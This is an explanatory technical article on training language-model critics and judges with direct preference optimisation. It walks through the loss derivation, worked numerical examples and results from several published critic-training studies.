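# Training language-model critics with direct preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse critiques

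## What a critic model is and why it is trained on comparisons

A critic is a language model that reads a question and an answer, then writes an assessment of the answer, called a critique. The critique may list errors, name strengths and suggest changes. The model that wrote the answer is called the actor, and in some systems it uses the critique to revise its answer. A critic is called a judge if its output ends with a verdict, which can be a score, a class such as "correct", or a choice between two answers.

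Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* that off-the-shelf language models are often poor evaluators, so developers train them to evaluate. Developers can give the model good critiques to copy, or they can show it two critiques of the same answer, one labelled preferred and the other dispreferred, and raise the probability of the preferred critique relative to the other. The two labelled critiques form a preference pair, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training on such pairs.

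### One wrong answer, two critiques

Take a piece of school arithmetic. Soldiers have to build a 2,000-metre line. They average 350 metres a day for the first three days. How much must they build on each of the two days that remain? The answer under review reads:

(2000 − 350 × 3) ÷ 2 = 1400 ÷ 2 = 700 metres a day

The expression on the left is correct, but the subtraction is wrong. Three days at 350 metres make 1,050, which leaves 950 metres, not 1,400, so the soldiers need 475 metres a day. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes this problem and answer among the cases given to Con-J, a judge they had trained. The two critiques below are illustrations, not taken from the paper.

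*Preferred:* The method is right but the subtraction is wrong. 350 × 3 is 1,050, and 2,000 − 1,050 is 950, not 1,400. Half of 950 is 475, so the answer should be 475 metres a day.

*Dispreferred:* The answer has a clear layout and is easy to follow. It would be stronger with a little more explanation of each step.

Nothing in the dispreferred critique is false. The layout is clear, and more explanation would do no harm. But the critique is useless, because a reader who relied on it would still believe the wrong answer, 700.

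Con-J had to choose between the wrong answer and a correct one that gave 475. It chose the correct one, but its written rationale called the wrong answer "straightforward and accurate" and never mentioned the subtraction. A judge can therefore reach the right verdict while writing a bad critique, and anyone who checks only the verdict will miss the problem with the critique.

### What critiques are for

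The oldest use of critic models is to help people find errors. Models now write more code than people can read closely, so checking is becoming the bottleneck in programming. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer at OpenAI that by October 2025 was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) a day. Programmers change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, which is a decent sign that the comments are useful but doesn't prove that they are right.

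Critiques also help with scoring answers. Many training methods need a score for every answer the actor produces, which is far more than people could supply. The usual scorer outputs only a number. A judge writes a critique before giving its score, so a person can see whether a low mark for the soldiers' answer is based on the subtraction or the layout. Writing the critique first may also make the score more accurate. Yu and colleagues trained a scorer this way and report that it predicted human preferences 3.7% to 7.3% more accurately than standard scorers and language-model judges.

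Critics can also guide revision. The actor answers, the critic writes a critique, and the actor uses it to try again. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains a critic for this loop while keeping the actor fixed. In its experiments, one pass through the loop beat twelve parallel answers from an actor trained with reinforcement learning. For revision to work, the actor must be able to act on the critique. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) therefore rewards a critique only if it identifies a real weakness, the actor follows it, and the revision improves on that weakness. It requires all three because a sound critique can be beyond the actor's abilities, and an answer can improve for reasons unrelated to the critique.

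These uses do not all need the same critic. Trębacz and colleagues accept an over-sensitive checker while a code-writing model is in training, since a missed bug does more harm there than a false alarm. For the reviewer whose comments people read, they accept missing some real bugs to get fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Which of two critiques is "better" therefore depends on who or what will read it, and whoever labels the preference pairs has to decide who the critic is for before training starts.

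### Learning from examples and learning from preferences

The simplest way to train a critic is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect example critiques and train the model to make each token (a word or a piece of one) in them more probable given the text before it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts this with preference training, which works on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid. In the soldiers' problem, SFT on the preferred critique raises the probability of both "The method is right but" and "950, not 1,400", without marking the second phrase as the one that matters.

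Preference training has traditionally gone through a reward model, which is a model that reads a text and returns a number, higher for better. People are bad at giving such numbers consistently. They are more consistent at saying which of two texts they prefer, so developers collect choices and work back to the numbers. For that they need a rule connecting the two, and the usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every text has a hidden score *r*, and that the chance of a person preferring text A to text B is

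$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The model's prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing. When the scores are equal, the model gives each critique a 50% chance of being chosen. If the critique that points out the subtraction error scores one point above the critique that offers praise, the model predicts that people will choose it 73% of the time, and with a three-point gap, 95%. Developers train the reward model by adjusting its scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

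The rule is a simplification because it gives each text a single score. If one rater cares about correctness and another about tone, the model has to combine both in that score.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these parts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual order. First, SFT produces a model that can do the task. Then people compare pairs of its outputs, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. Finally, the language model writes new texts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring texts more probable. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model's scores are reliable only on texts like those it was trained on. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert now treats it as one of a larger set of training methods,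 alongside reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result.

### Two early critics trained without DPO

Two OpenAI projects, one using SFT and the other RLHF, set the pattern for later work on critics. Their figures are for models that OpenAI has long since replaced.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, fine-tuned language models on critiques that people had written. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. People shown eight model-written critiques of a summary found about 50% more faults in it than people working alone. Some summaries contained a deliberately hidden flaw, which readers found 45% of the time with help and 27% without. To check whether readers were simply accepting the model's suggestions, the writers of these misleading summaries judged the readers'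 critiques. They rated 71% valid with help and 73% without, so the extra critiques were not mostly invalid. Large models could also use critiques to improve their own summaries, but small ones gained little or nothing. People rated the model's critiques well below human ones, though.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a code critic from the GPT-4 family, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. Each contractor then rated several critiques of the code they had altered, knowing exactly where the bug was. The team fitted a reward model to these ratings and trained the critic against it.

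On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and to ChatGPT's equally often. CriticGPT also invented bugs, less often than ChatGPT but far more often than people. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people working with CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT did alone, and that in more than 60% of cases a second trainer preferred their critiques to those of people working without it. McAleese and colleagues also found that CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the bugs inserted into its training data. The errors a critic learns from may differ from those it meets later. The team behind OpenAI's later code reviewer says that CriticGPT shaped the team's methods but was not suitable for practical deployment.

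### Why compare critiques instead of writing them

Good critiques take skilled people a long time to write. McAleese and colleagues' contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about fifty minutes to write one critique. Even so, they made fewer comments than people with a model's help, and sometimes did not know the software library in question. SFT on such critiques teaches a model to reproduce their omissions and gaps in knowledge.

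Yet when the same pool of contractors rated critiques, they preferred CriticGPT's to their colleagues' more often than not. They could recognise a better critique than they had managed to write. This is the main argument for training on comparisons, and it applies beyond critics. Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

A correct verdict can be even easier to get. For the soldiers' problem, developers only need to know that 475 is right and 700 is wrong, and don't have to read any critiques. They can then have a judge assess the two answers many times and sort its outputs by whether they pick the right one. Ye and colleagues build on this, and argue that as models improve, people may not always be able to write better judgments than the models can, whereas a preference between two answers stays much easier to get.

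Comparisons are less trustworthy than their convenience suggests. When McAleese and colleagues asked two contractors to compare the same pair of critiques, the contractors often disagreed about which was better overall. They agreed much more often when they had a description of a known bug to refer to. Critics trained only on comparisons for code with no inserted bugs did much worse on the team's automated tests, and the team suspects that the noisier labels were the cause. The team also warns that style affects people's preferences, and that a rater may be unable to check an obscure claim or notice what a critique has missed.

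Comparing two critiques is easy mainly for a rater who already knows where the error is. A rater who hasn't done the subtraction may well prefer the polite critique to the one that gives 475, and that mistaken label will look like any other in the training data.

RLHF uses such labels to train a separate reward model, then uses that model to train the critic with reinforcement learning. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips both steps. It trains the critic directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred critique relative to the dispreferred one, and measures the change against a frozen copy of the model from before training.

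## How the loss changes the critic

The DPO loss comes from the same objective as RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues derived the optimal model for that objective, then used the result to express the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities.

The input *x* is the question together with the answer under review, and *c* is a critique. The model in training is π, and π(*c*|*x*) is the probability that it writes *c* when given *x*. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before training. All logarithms are natural.

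### From a reward to a loss

For each input, RLHF looks for the model that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,c)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the critiques the model writes. The second penalises the model for differing from the reference model. It contains the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(*c*|*x*)/π_ref(*c*|*x*)) over those same critiques. This logarithm, called the critique's log-ratio, is 0 if both models give the critique the same probability and 1 if the trained model makes it about 2.7 times as likely as the reference model does. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty.

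Both terms are averages over the same critiques, so they combine into the average of *r* − β × log-ratio. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c|x)} - \frac{r(x,c)}{\beta}\right] = \min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c|x)\,e^{r(x,c)/\beta}}\right]$$

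The denominator on the right is the reference model's probability for a critique, scaled according to its reward. These scaled values do not generally add up to one, so they aren't probabilities yet. Dividing each by their total, Z(*x*), makes them into a distribution:

$$\pi^*(c|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(c|x)\,e^{r(x,c)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{c}\pi_{\text{ref}}(c|x)\,e^{r(x,c)/\beta}$$

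The quantity to minimise is now KL(π‖π\*) − log Z(*x*). Training cannot change Z(*x*), which depends only on the input, the reference model and the reward. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is π\*.

Suppose a reference model could write only two critiques of the soldiers' answer. It corrects the subtraction with probability 10% and praises the layout with probability 90%. Let the rewards be 0.2 and 0 respectively, and let β be 0.1. Multiplying the first probability by e², about 7.39, gives 0.739, and the second stays at 0.9. Dividing both by their total, Z(*x*) = 1.639, gives an ideal model that writes the correction 45% of the time and the praise 55%.

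A real critic can write an astronomical number of critiques, so nobody can add up Z(*x*) this way. DPO avoids the sum by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the ideal model:

$$r(x,c) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

In the example, β times the log-ratio is 0.151 for the useful critique and −0.049 for the praise. Adding the last term, β log Z(*x*), which is 0.049 for both, recovers the original rewards, 0.2 and 0. The gap between the two critiques is 0.2 with or without this term. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on that gap, so the term, which can't be computed in practice, cancels out.

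Write *c*⁺ for the preferred critique and *c*⁻ for the dispreferred one. The margin *m* is the first critique's log-ratio minus the second's:

$$m = \log\frac{\pi(c^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(c^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c^-|x)}$$

Under Bradley–Terry, the probability that a rater prefers *c*⁺ is σ(β*m*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). DPO adjusts the language model to make the choices in the training data as probable as possible, which means minimising, on average over all pairs,

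$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta m)$$

This is the loss developers use to fit a reward model, with β times the log-ratio in place of the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues call β times the log-ratio an implicit reward. They also prove that for any reward function, some model has an implicit reward equal to it, up to a constant for each input, provided the reference model gives every text a probability above zero. The proof shows only that such a model exists, and a real network trained on a limited set of pairs may end up some way from π\*.

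### Why both critiques must answer the same input

The cancellation works only if both critiques in a pair have the same *x*. If one critique were about the soldiers' answer and the other about an essay, the difference in rewards would include β log Z(*x*₁) − β log Z(*x*₂), and neither quantity is available. The training program would still run on such a pair without an error, but the result would no longer be the solution to the RLHF objective.

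Choices in the preference data depend only on the gaps between the critiques' scores, so choices between critiques of one answer contain no information about how those critiques compare with critiques of another answer.

"The same input" covers everything the critic reads before it starts to write. For a judge that chooses between two answers, this includes the instructions, the question and both answers, so Ye and colleagues condition both of Con-J's judgments on the same prompt. In *RBTACT*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) train a model to write peer-review comments on scientific papers. The input is a paper and an aspect of it, such as its experiments or its writing, and they only pair comments on the same aspect of the same paper.

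Using the same input for both critiques in a pair also makes it harder for the critic to rely on stock phrases. Ye and colleagues give the example of two judgments, one that answer 1 has logical errors and answer 2 is better, and the other the reverse. Each is right for some prompts and wrong for others. A model trained to copy right judgments can learn their common wording without learning when each judgment applies. Suppose the same two texts form a pair for two prompts, with the labels swapped. The model then has to use the prompt to bring its average loss below the initial 0.693, because if it ignored the prompt, its margin would be *m* on one pair and −*m* on the other.

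### Where the reference comes from

Every log-ratio is measured against the reference model, so developers have to choose that model carefully. Rafailov and colleagues recommend the SFT model that produced the texts in the pairs. If that model is unavailable, they first fine-tune a model on the preferred texts to bring the reference closer to the source of the data.

Wu and colleagues follow the recommendation in part, using a model they had fine-tuned on review comments. Con-J starts from a general instruction-following model with no SFT on critiques. So do the SFR-Judge models, which Wang, Xu and colleagues trained at Salesforce (*Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, 2025). DPO therefore has to teach these models to judge as well as refine their judgement.

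### What each update does

The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters θ raises the loss fastest, so training steps the opposite way. For a single pair it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(c^+|x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi(c^-|x)\Big]$$

The term in square brackets points the update towards a higher probability for the preferred critique and a lower one for the dispreferred critique. Because the reference model is frozen, it contributes nothing to this term and affects the update only through the weight in front, βσ(−βm).

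Each pair's weight is β times the probability that the model's implicit reward gives to the wrong choice. At the start of training, this probability is one half for every pair. It shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs the critic has learned to separate have less influence. As the margin becomes more negative, the weight rises towards its maximum, β.

Without such a weight, training can ruin the model. Rafailov and colleagues tried unlikelihood training, a simpler method that raises the log-probability of preferred texts and lowers that of dispreferred ones, with no reference model and no weight that shrinks as the margin grows. When summarising Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote the word "when" dozens of times in a row. Rafailov and colleagues blame the unlimited pressure to make texts less likely, since a log-probability has no lower bound. Under DPO with β = 0.1, the weight at a margin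 of 100 is about 0.000005, so almost none of this pressure remains.

The weight causes a problem when labels are wrong, though. Suppose a rater preferred the polite critique to the one that gives 475. As the critic learns from correctly labelled pairs to favour critiques that find errors, its margin on this pair may turn negative, and the mistaken label then gets more weight than the correct ones. The formula gives a high weight to any pair with a negative margin, whether the critic has yet to learn it or the label is wrong.

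### One pair in numbers

For the same two critiques of the soldiers' answer, suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model gives the useful critique a log-probability of −80 and the praise −60. The trained model starts as an exact copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios are initially zero. After some training, the log-probability of the useful critique has risen to −76 and that of the praise has fallen to −66.

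| | At the start | After some training |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the preferred critique | −80 | −76 |
| Log-probability of the dispreferred critique | −60 | −66 |
| Margin | 0 | 10 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.313 |
| Gradient weight | 0.05 | 0.027 |

The log-ratios are now +4 and −6, so the margin is 10 and β times the margin is 1. The useful critique's implicit reward is therefore one point higher than the other's, which gives it a Bradley–Terry probability of σ(1), or 0.73, of being preferred. The loss is −log σ(1), or 0.313. The gradient weight is 0.1 × 0.27, a little over half its starting value.

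The critic is still more likely to write the praise than the useful critique. Their log-probabilities are −66 and −76, so the praise is about 22,000 times as probable. This is a large improvement, because the praise was 485 million times as probable before training. The two critiques become equally likely only when the margin reaches 20, where the loss is 0.127.

DPO ranks critiques by how far their probabilities have moved from the reference model's, not by the probabilities themselves. A developer who counts a pair as learned once its margin is positive may therefore count one where the critic still favours the worse critique. Every pair also starts with a loss of 0.693 and a weight of 0.05, even if the reference model already makes the useful critique much more likely than the other.

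These probabilities are for exact wordings. A log-probability of −60 is a chance of about one in 10²⁶, so the critic will almost certainly never write either text word for word. Training on the pair is useful only if the change carries over to other critiques, both those that find errors and those that don't. The loss on the pair doesn't measure whether it does.

The same margin can also arise in a less desirable way, with both critiques becoming less likely. If the log-probability of the useful critique had fallen to −84 and that of the praise to −74, the log-ratios would be −4 and −14, giving the same margin of 10 and the same loss of 0.313. Researchers call such a fall in the preferred text's probability "likelihood displacement".

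### How length enters the margin

A language model writes one token at a time, so the log-probability of a critique is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log\pi(c|x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|c|}\log\pi(c_t\,|\,x, c_1, \dots, c_{t-1})$$

Here |*c*| is the number of tokens in the critique. Suppose the useful critique has 80 tokens and the praise has 60, and the reference model's log-probability averages −1 per token in both. The totals would then be the −80 and −60 above, and the praise would be more likely only because it is shorter.

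Measuring against the reference removes this starting advantage, but length still affects the size of the changes. The useful critique gained 4 over 80 tokens, or 0.05 a token, and the praise lost 6 over 60 tokens, or 0.1 a token. If the useful critique had been 400 tokens long, the same gain per token would have added 20 to the margin instead of 4. Small, uniform shifts across the wording of long critiques can therefore lower the loss as much as a large shift in the few tokens where the critique names the error. When preferred critiques are longer on average, the critic may also learn to write longer critiques. In Wu and colleagues' pairs, preferred comments are only slightly longer, averaging 65 tokens against 63 for dispreferred ones.

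When both critiques open with the same words, such as "The method is right but", those words add nothing to the margin, because they follow the same input and so have the same probability in each critique. This cancellation ends at the first token that differs. After that, even identical phrases can have different probabilities, because they follow different text.

Summing over tokens creates a further difficulty when training a judge. Wang and colleagues point out that only a few tokens in a long critique determine the verdict, and that the rest may dilute their training signal. They give the example of a paragraph comparing two answers that ends with the single letter B. After several sentences on why answer B is better, both the trained model and the reference model will also probably give "B" a probability near one, so its log-ratio will be near zero. To train the verdict more directly,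 Wang and colleagues add pairs that contain verdicts without critiques.

### Adding imitation to the loss

Since the DPO loss depends only on the margin, some developers add an SFT term that rewards the model for making the preferred critique likelier in its own right. The combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\beta m) - \lambda\log\pi(c^+|x)$$

where λ is the weight on imitation. SFR-Judge and Con-J both use this form, with very different weights.

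Wang and colleagues add the SFT loss for two related reasons. The first is that DPO alone suits data in which the preferred text is better than the alternative but may still be poor. The second is that their preferred critiques end in verdicts that match known labels, so they regard these critiques as nearly good enough to copy. They add the SFT loss at full weight but divide the log-probability by the combined number of tokens in the critique and the input, which makes λ equal to 1/(|*c*⁺| + |*x*|). Ye and colleagues add the SFT loss to limit over-optimisation, in which training keeps lowering the loss after the judge has stopped improving. They don't divide the log-probability by length, and they set λ to 10⁻⁶.

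In the SFR-Judge loss, the SFT term has less influence than "full weight" suggests. Suppose the preferred critique has 80 tokens and the input, including the instructions to the judge, has 720. The SFT term's weight, λ, is then 1/800, or 0.00125. Both terms raise the log-probability of the preferred critique, but with β = 0.1 the DPO term starts with a weight of 0.05, which is 40 times as large. At a margin of 10 it is still about 21 times as large. The SFT term becomes the larger of the two only when the margin passes about 44, by which point the judge already separates the pair widely.

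With Con-J's weight on the SFT term, the DPO gradient is initially 50,000 times the SFT gradient, and the two become equal only when the margin reaches about 115. Unless margins grow that large, the SFT term seems unlikely to do much to restrain the model.

The SFT term also trains the critic to imitate any errors in the preferred judgment. Con-J's judgment on the soldiers' problem, for example, gave the right verdict but a false rationale. If a judgment like that were preferred in a pair, the SFT term would make both the correct verdict and the false rationale more probable.

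The loss printed in the SFR-Judge paper uses the plain ratios π/π_ref where DPO uses their logarithms. This is probably a slip, since Wang and colleagues present the method as DPO and cite the original paper. An implementation that followed the printed formula would behave quite differently from DPO. In the worked example, the ratios are 54.6 for the useful critique and 0.0025 for the praise, so lowering the probability of the praise any further would make almost no difference to the loss.

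### Pairs with numerical ratings

The standard loss does not account for how much better the preferred critique is. Some judges give numerical ratings, which provide a rough measure of the difference. *Themis* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) builds this measure into the loss for a judge that writes an analysis of a text and then rates it.

They had GPT-4 evaluate each text ten times and took its most frequent rating as the correct one. An evaluation with that rating could be the preferred half of a pair, and an evaluation with any other rating the dispreferred half. Their loss subtracts a multiple of the gap between the two ratings, R(*c*⁺) and R(*c*⁻):

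$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Themis}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta m - \alpha\,|R(c^+) - R(c^-)|\big)$$

The ratings are fixed numbers in the training data, so they don't affect the direction of each update. They change only its weight, which becomes βσ(α|R(*c*⁺) − R(*c*⁻)| − βm).

Hu and colleagues set α to 1. Suppose the correct rating is 5 and the dispreferred evaluation gives 2, and take β as 0.1 for illustration. At the start of training, the loss is 3.05 instead of 0.693, and the gradient weight is 0.095 instead of 0.05. The margin has to reach 30 before the loss falls to 0.693, whereas a margin of 10 is enough if the dispreferred evaluation gives 4. The judge therefore needs a larger margin when the dispreferred rating is further from the correct one.

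Hu and colleagues explain the subtraction as a way to treat pairs more equally. They argue that a large difference in ratings already implies a large difference in preference, so the loss should allow for it. However, the subtraction gives pairs with large gaps more weight in the updates. They also favoured such pairs when selecting their 10,000 training pairs, because they considered the preference more reliable when the ratings are far apart.

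Across six datasets, the average Spearman correlation between the judge's ratings and human ratings was 0.508 after SFT alone, 0.528 after standard DPO and 0.542 with the modified loss. This correlation is 1 if the two sets of ratings put the texts in the same order and around 0 if they are unrelated. The change to the loss therefore added 0.014 to the 0.020 gained from standard DPO. That is a modest improvement from a single comparison, and the correlation doesn't measure whether the judge's written analyses improved as well.

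## Pairs labelled by whether the verdict is right

DPO needs pairs of critiques with the better one marked. For judges, developers usually choose the better one by its verdict alone. They sample several judgements of the same answers from a model, then pair one whose verdict matches a known label with one whose verdict doesn't.

In the soldiers' problem, any judgment that picks the answer of 475 metres can be paired, as the preferred one, with any judgment that picks 700 metres. The method also works for judges that rate or classify a single answer, with a known rating or class as the label. Wang and colleagues point out that human-annotated datasets usually contain only such labels, because written critiques are too expensive to collect.

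### Con-J: eight attempts and two hints

*Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025), the published version of their preprint, describes Con-J, a model trained on its own judgments. Con-J starts from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a general model with seven billion parameters. The model reads a question and two answers, then writes a rationale and the number of the better answer. It generates eight sampled judgments for each input. A judgment that never names a better answer counts as wrong, so some pairs train the model only to give a verdict.

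If each judgment appears in only one pair, eight samples yield at most four pairs, which happens when four judgments are right and four are wrong. The algorithm printed in the preprint by Ye and colleagues pairs every right judgment with every wrong one, which would give sixteen pairs.

Often an input yields no pair, because its eight sampled judgments are all right or all wrong. If the model picks the right answer 90% of the time on some input, all eight samples will be right 43% of the time, and at 95% this rises to 66%. The model has the most to learn from inputs where it picks the wrong answer every time, but these provide no right judgment to prefer.

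Ye and colleagues introduce hints as a remedy for inputs where all the sampled judgments agree. They tell the model which answer is better and ask it for a rationale, once with the true label and once with the false one. This gives them a right and a wrong judgment for any input. The preprint's algorithm adds a hinted pair for every input, including those where the samples disagree.

The training prompt omits the hint, so Con-J learns to write, without being told the verdict, a judgment that its base model wrote after being told it. Such a rationale is an argument for a given verdict and may have little to do with how a judge could have reached it.

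The hints made a large difference on two of the three datasets. All figures below are percentages of correct choices. One person labelled each pair of answers in the data, and another checked the label.

| | Creative writing | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| Con-J without hints | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| Con-J | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |
| Reward model, same data | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.4 |
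| GPT-4o | 55.6 | 74.8 | 68.1 |

The gain from hints is not statistically significant on code. Hints also add pairs to inputs that already had some, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from covering inputs that had none. Con-J is significantly more accurate than the reward model only on creative writing. On maths and code the two are about equally accurate, and Con-J also gives a rationale.

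### SFR-Judge: one teacher and 680,000 pairs

To train the SFR-Judge models, Wang and colleagues had a teacher model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, judge each input 20 times at a temperature of 0.7, a moderate level of randomness. They took their labels from 22 datasets, 17 of them annotated by people. The tasks were choosing between two answers, giving ratings from 1 to 5, and making yes-or-no classifications. After balancing the labels, they had 680,000 pairs, including two unusual types described below. They trained models with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters. The largest started as a copy of the teacher, so only the two smaller ones learned from a stronger model.

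The same teacher wrote both critiques in each pair. In an early experiment, Wang and colleagues took the wrong judgments from a much weaker model instead. Average accuracy on choices fell from 78.8% to 77.6%, and the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers swapped places fell from 85.9% to 80.7%. They had expected this because they thought DPO benefits from pairs whose halves are hard to tell apart. When different models write the two halves, a judge can also lower its loss by learning to write like the stronger model, regardless of the answers under review.

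Wang and colleagues tested the trained judges on 13 benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, for benchmarks that ask for a choice or classification, and average correlation with reference ratings for the rest.

| | Choices (7 benchmarks) | Ratings (4) | Classifications (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFR-Judge 70B | 84.3 | 0.76 | 85.6 |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 81.5 | 0.70 | 84.1 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 80.9 | 0.68 | 85.4 |
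| GPT-4o | 76.8 | 0.75 | 85.5 |

Even the 8B judge beat GPT-4o, then a leading model, at choosing between answers, but it was clearly worse at rating them. The accuracies for choosing are somewhat inflated for every model in the table, because on all but one of those benchmarks Wang and colleagues ran each judge with the answers in both orders and reported the better run.

Comparing each judge with its own starting model shows more clearly what the training did. With the best of several prompts, the untrained 8B model averaged 71.6% on choices, and training added about nine points. The untrained 70B model already averaged 82.1%, and training added about two. Much of the 8B judge's improvement may therefore come from copying a stronger judge. The 70B model had no stronger judge to copy, but its gain on ratings was more substantial, from 0.67 to 0.76.

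### Why the verdict gets so little of the signal

A judgment consists of reasons *r* followed by a verdict *v*, so its log-probability has two parts:

$$\log\pi(c|x) = \log\pi(r|x) + \log\pi(v|x,r)$$

The margin splits in the same way, into a part from the reasons and a part from the verdict. The verdict's part is usually tiny because the verdict is already clear from the reasons. The reasons' part includes every other difference between the two judgments. For example, one may open with the strengths of answer A and the other with its length, or only one may quote the question. Training can lower the loss by favouring the preferred judgment on any of these differences, though most have no bearing on which verdict is right. The accidental differences should roughly cancel out over many pairs, but they add noise to every update.

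### Pairs with the critique removed

In SFR-Judge's training data, 15% of the pairs contain only verdicts. Wang and colleagues delete the critiques from existing pairs and change the instructions to ask for a verdict alone. For a choice between two answers, the preferred text might be "B" and the dispreferred text "A".

The margin on a verdict-only pair is the change in the log of the odds between the two verdicts. Suppose the reference model gives the right verdict, B, a probability of 60% and A 40%, and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%. The odds have risen by a factor of 6, from 1.5 to 9, so the margin is log 6, or 1.79. With β = 0.1, the loss has fallen only from 0.693 to 0.608, and the pair keeps 91% of its initial weight in the updates. A long critique can reach a margin of 10 through small shifts spread over dozens of tokens, which nearly halves its weight. The odds on a verdict-only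 pair would have to rise by a factor of 22,000 to reach the same margin. Verdict-only pairs therefore keep moving the model towards the right choice long after many of the longer pairs have lost much of their weight.

### Pairs that reconstruct the answer

Another 15% of the pairs reverse the judge's task. The model reads the question and a critique that ended in the right verdict, and has to write the answer the critique was about. The preferred text is the real answer, and the dispreferred text is a reconstruction by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Wang and colleagues reason that a critique may not preserve everything in an answer, so any reconstruction will be worse than the original.

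The purpose is to make the judge connect critiques with the content of answers. A critique saying that the answer to the soldiers question subtracts 1,050 from 2,000 and gets 1,400 gives almost enough detail to reconstruct the mistake, while praise for the layout would fit thousands of answers. The labels don't reflect this difference, because the original answer is preferred however vague the critique is.

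The remaining 70% are ordinary pairs of critiques with verdicts. To measure what the two additions contributed, Wang and colleagues trained further 8B judges with one type left out:

| 8B model | Choices | Classifications | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.3 | 82.4 | 0.55 |
| Without verdict-only pairs | 76.3 | 84.3 | 0.68 |
| Without reconstruction pairs | 80.3 | 84.8 | 0.70 |
| All three types | 80.9 | 85.4 | 0.68 |

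Verdict-only pairs added 4.6 points on choices, nearly half of the total gain, though they made up only 15% of the data. This is good evidence that the longer pairs were training the verdict poorly. Reconstruction pairs added only 0.6 points on both choices and classifications, and slightly lowered the correlation for ratings. Differences that small could easily come from chance variation between training runs.

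Wang and colleagues say the reconstruction task also made the 70B judge better at rewriting weak answers. They trained a smaller model to prefer the judge's rewrites to the originals, then compared its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. It won 44.3% of the comparisons, against 43.6% for a model trained on rewrites by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct without the judge's training. The 0.7-point difference is small and could come from any part of that training.

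### Pairs that differ only where the judgments do

Removing the critique strengthens the signal for the verdict but teaches the judge nothing about reasons. *IF-CRITIC* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the critique and makes the two halves of each pair as similar as possible. The critic checks whether an answer obeys every constraint in its instructions. A separate model turns the instructions into a checklist, and the critic writes a short explanation and a verdict of "followed" or "not followed" for each item.

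An instruction might ask for a product description that mentions the price, has no exclamation marks and is no more than 50 words long. The answer under review meets the first two constraints but is 62 words long. The critic judges the price and punctuation correctly but says the length is fine. This critique becomes the dispreferred half of a pair. To make the preferred half, Wen and colleagues copy it and replace only the segment on length with an explanation from another of the critic's own samples that reached the correct verdict.

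The first two segments are identical, so they cancel and the whole margin comes from the segment on length. If length had been first on the checklist, the other two would have cancelled only approximately.

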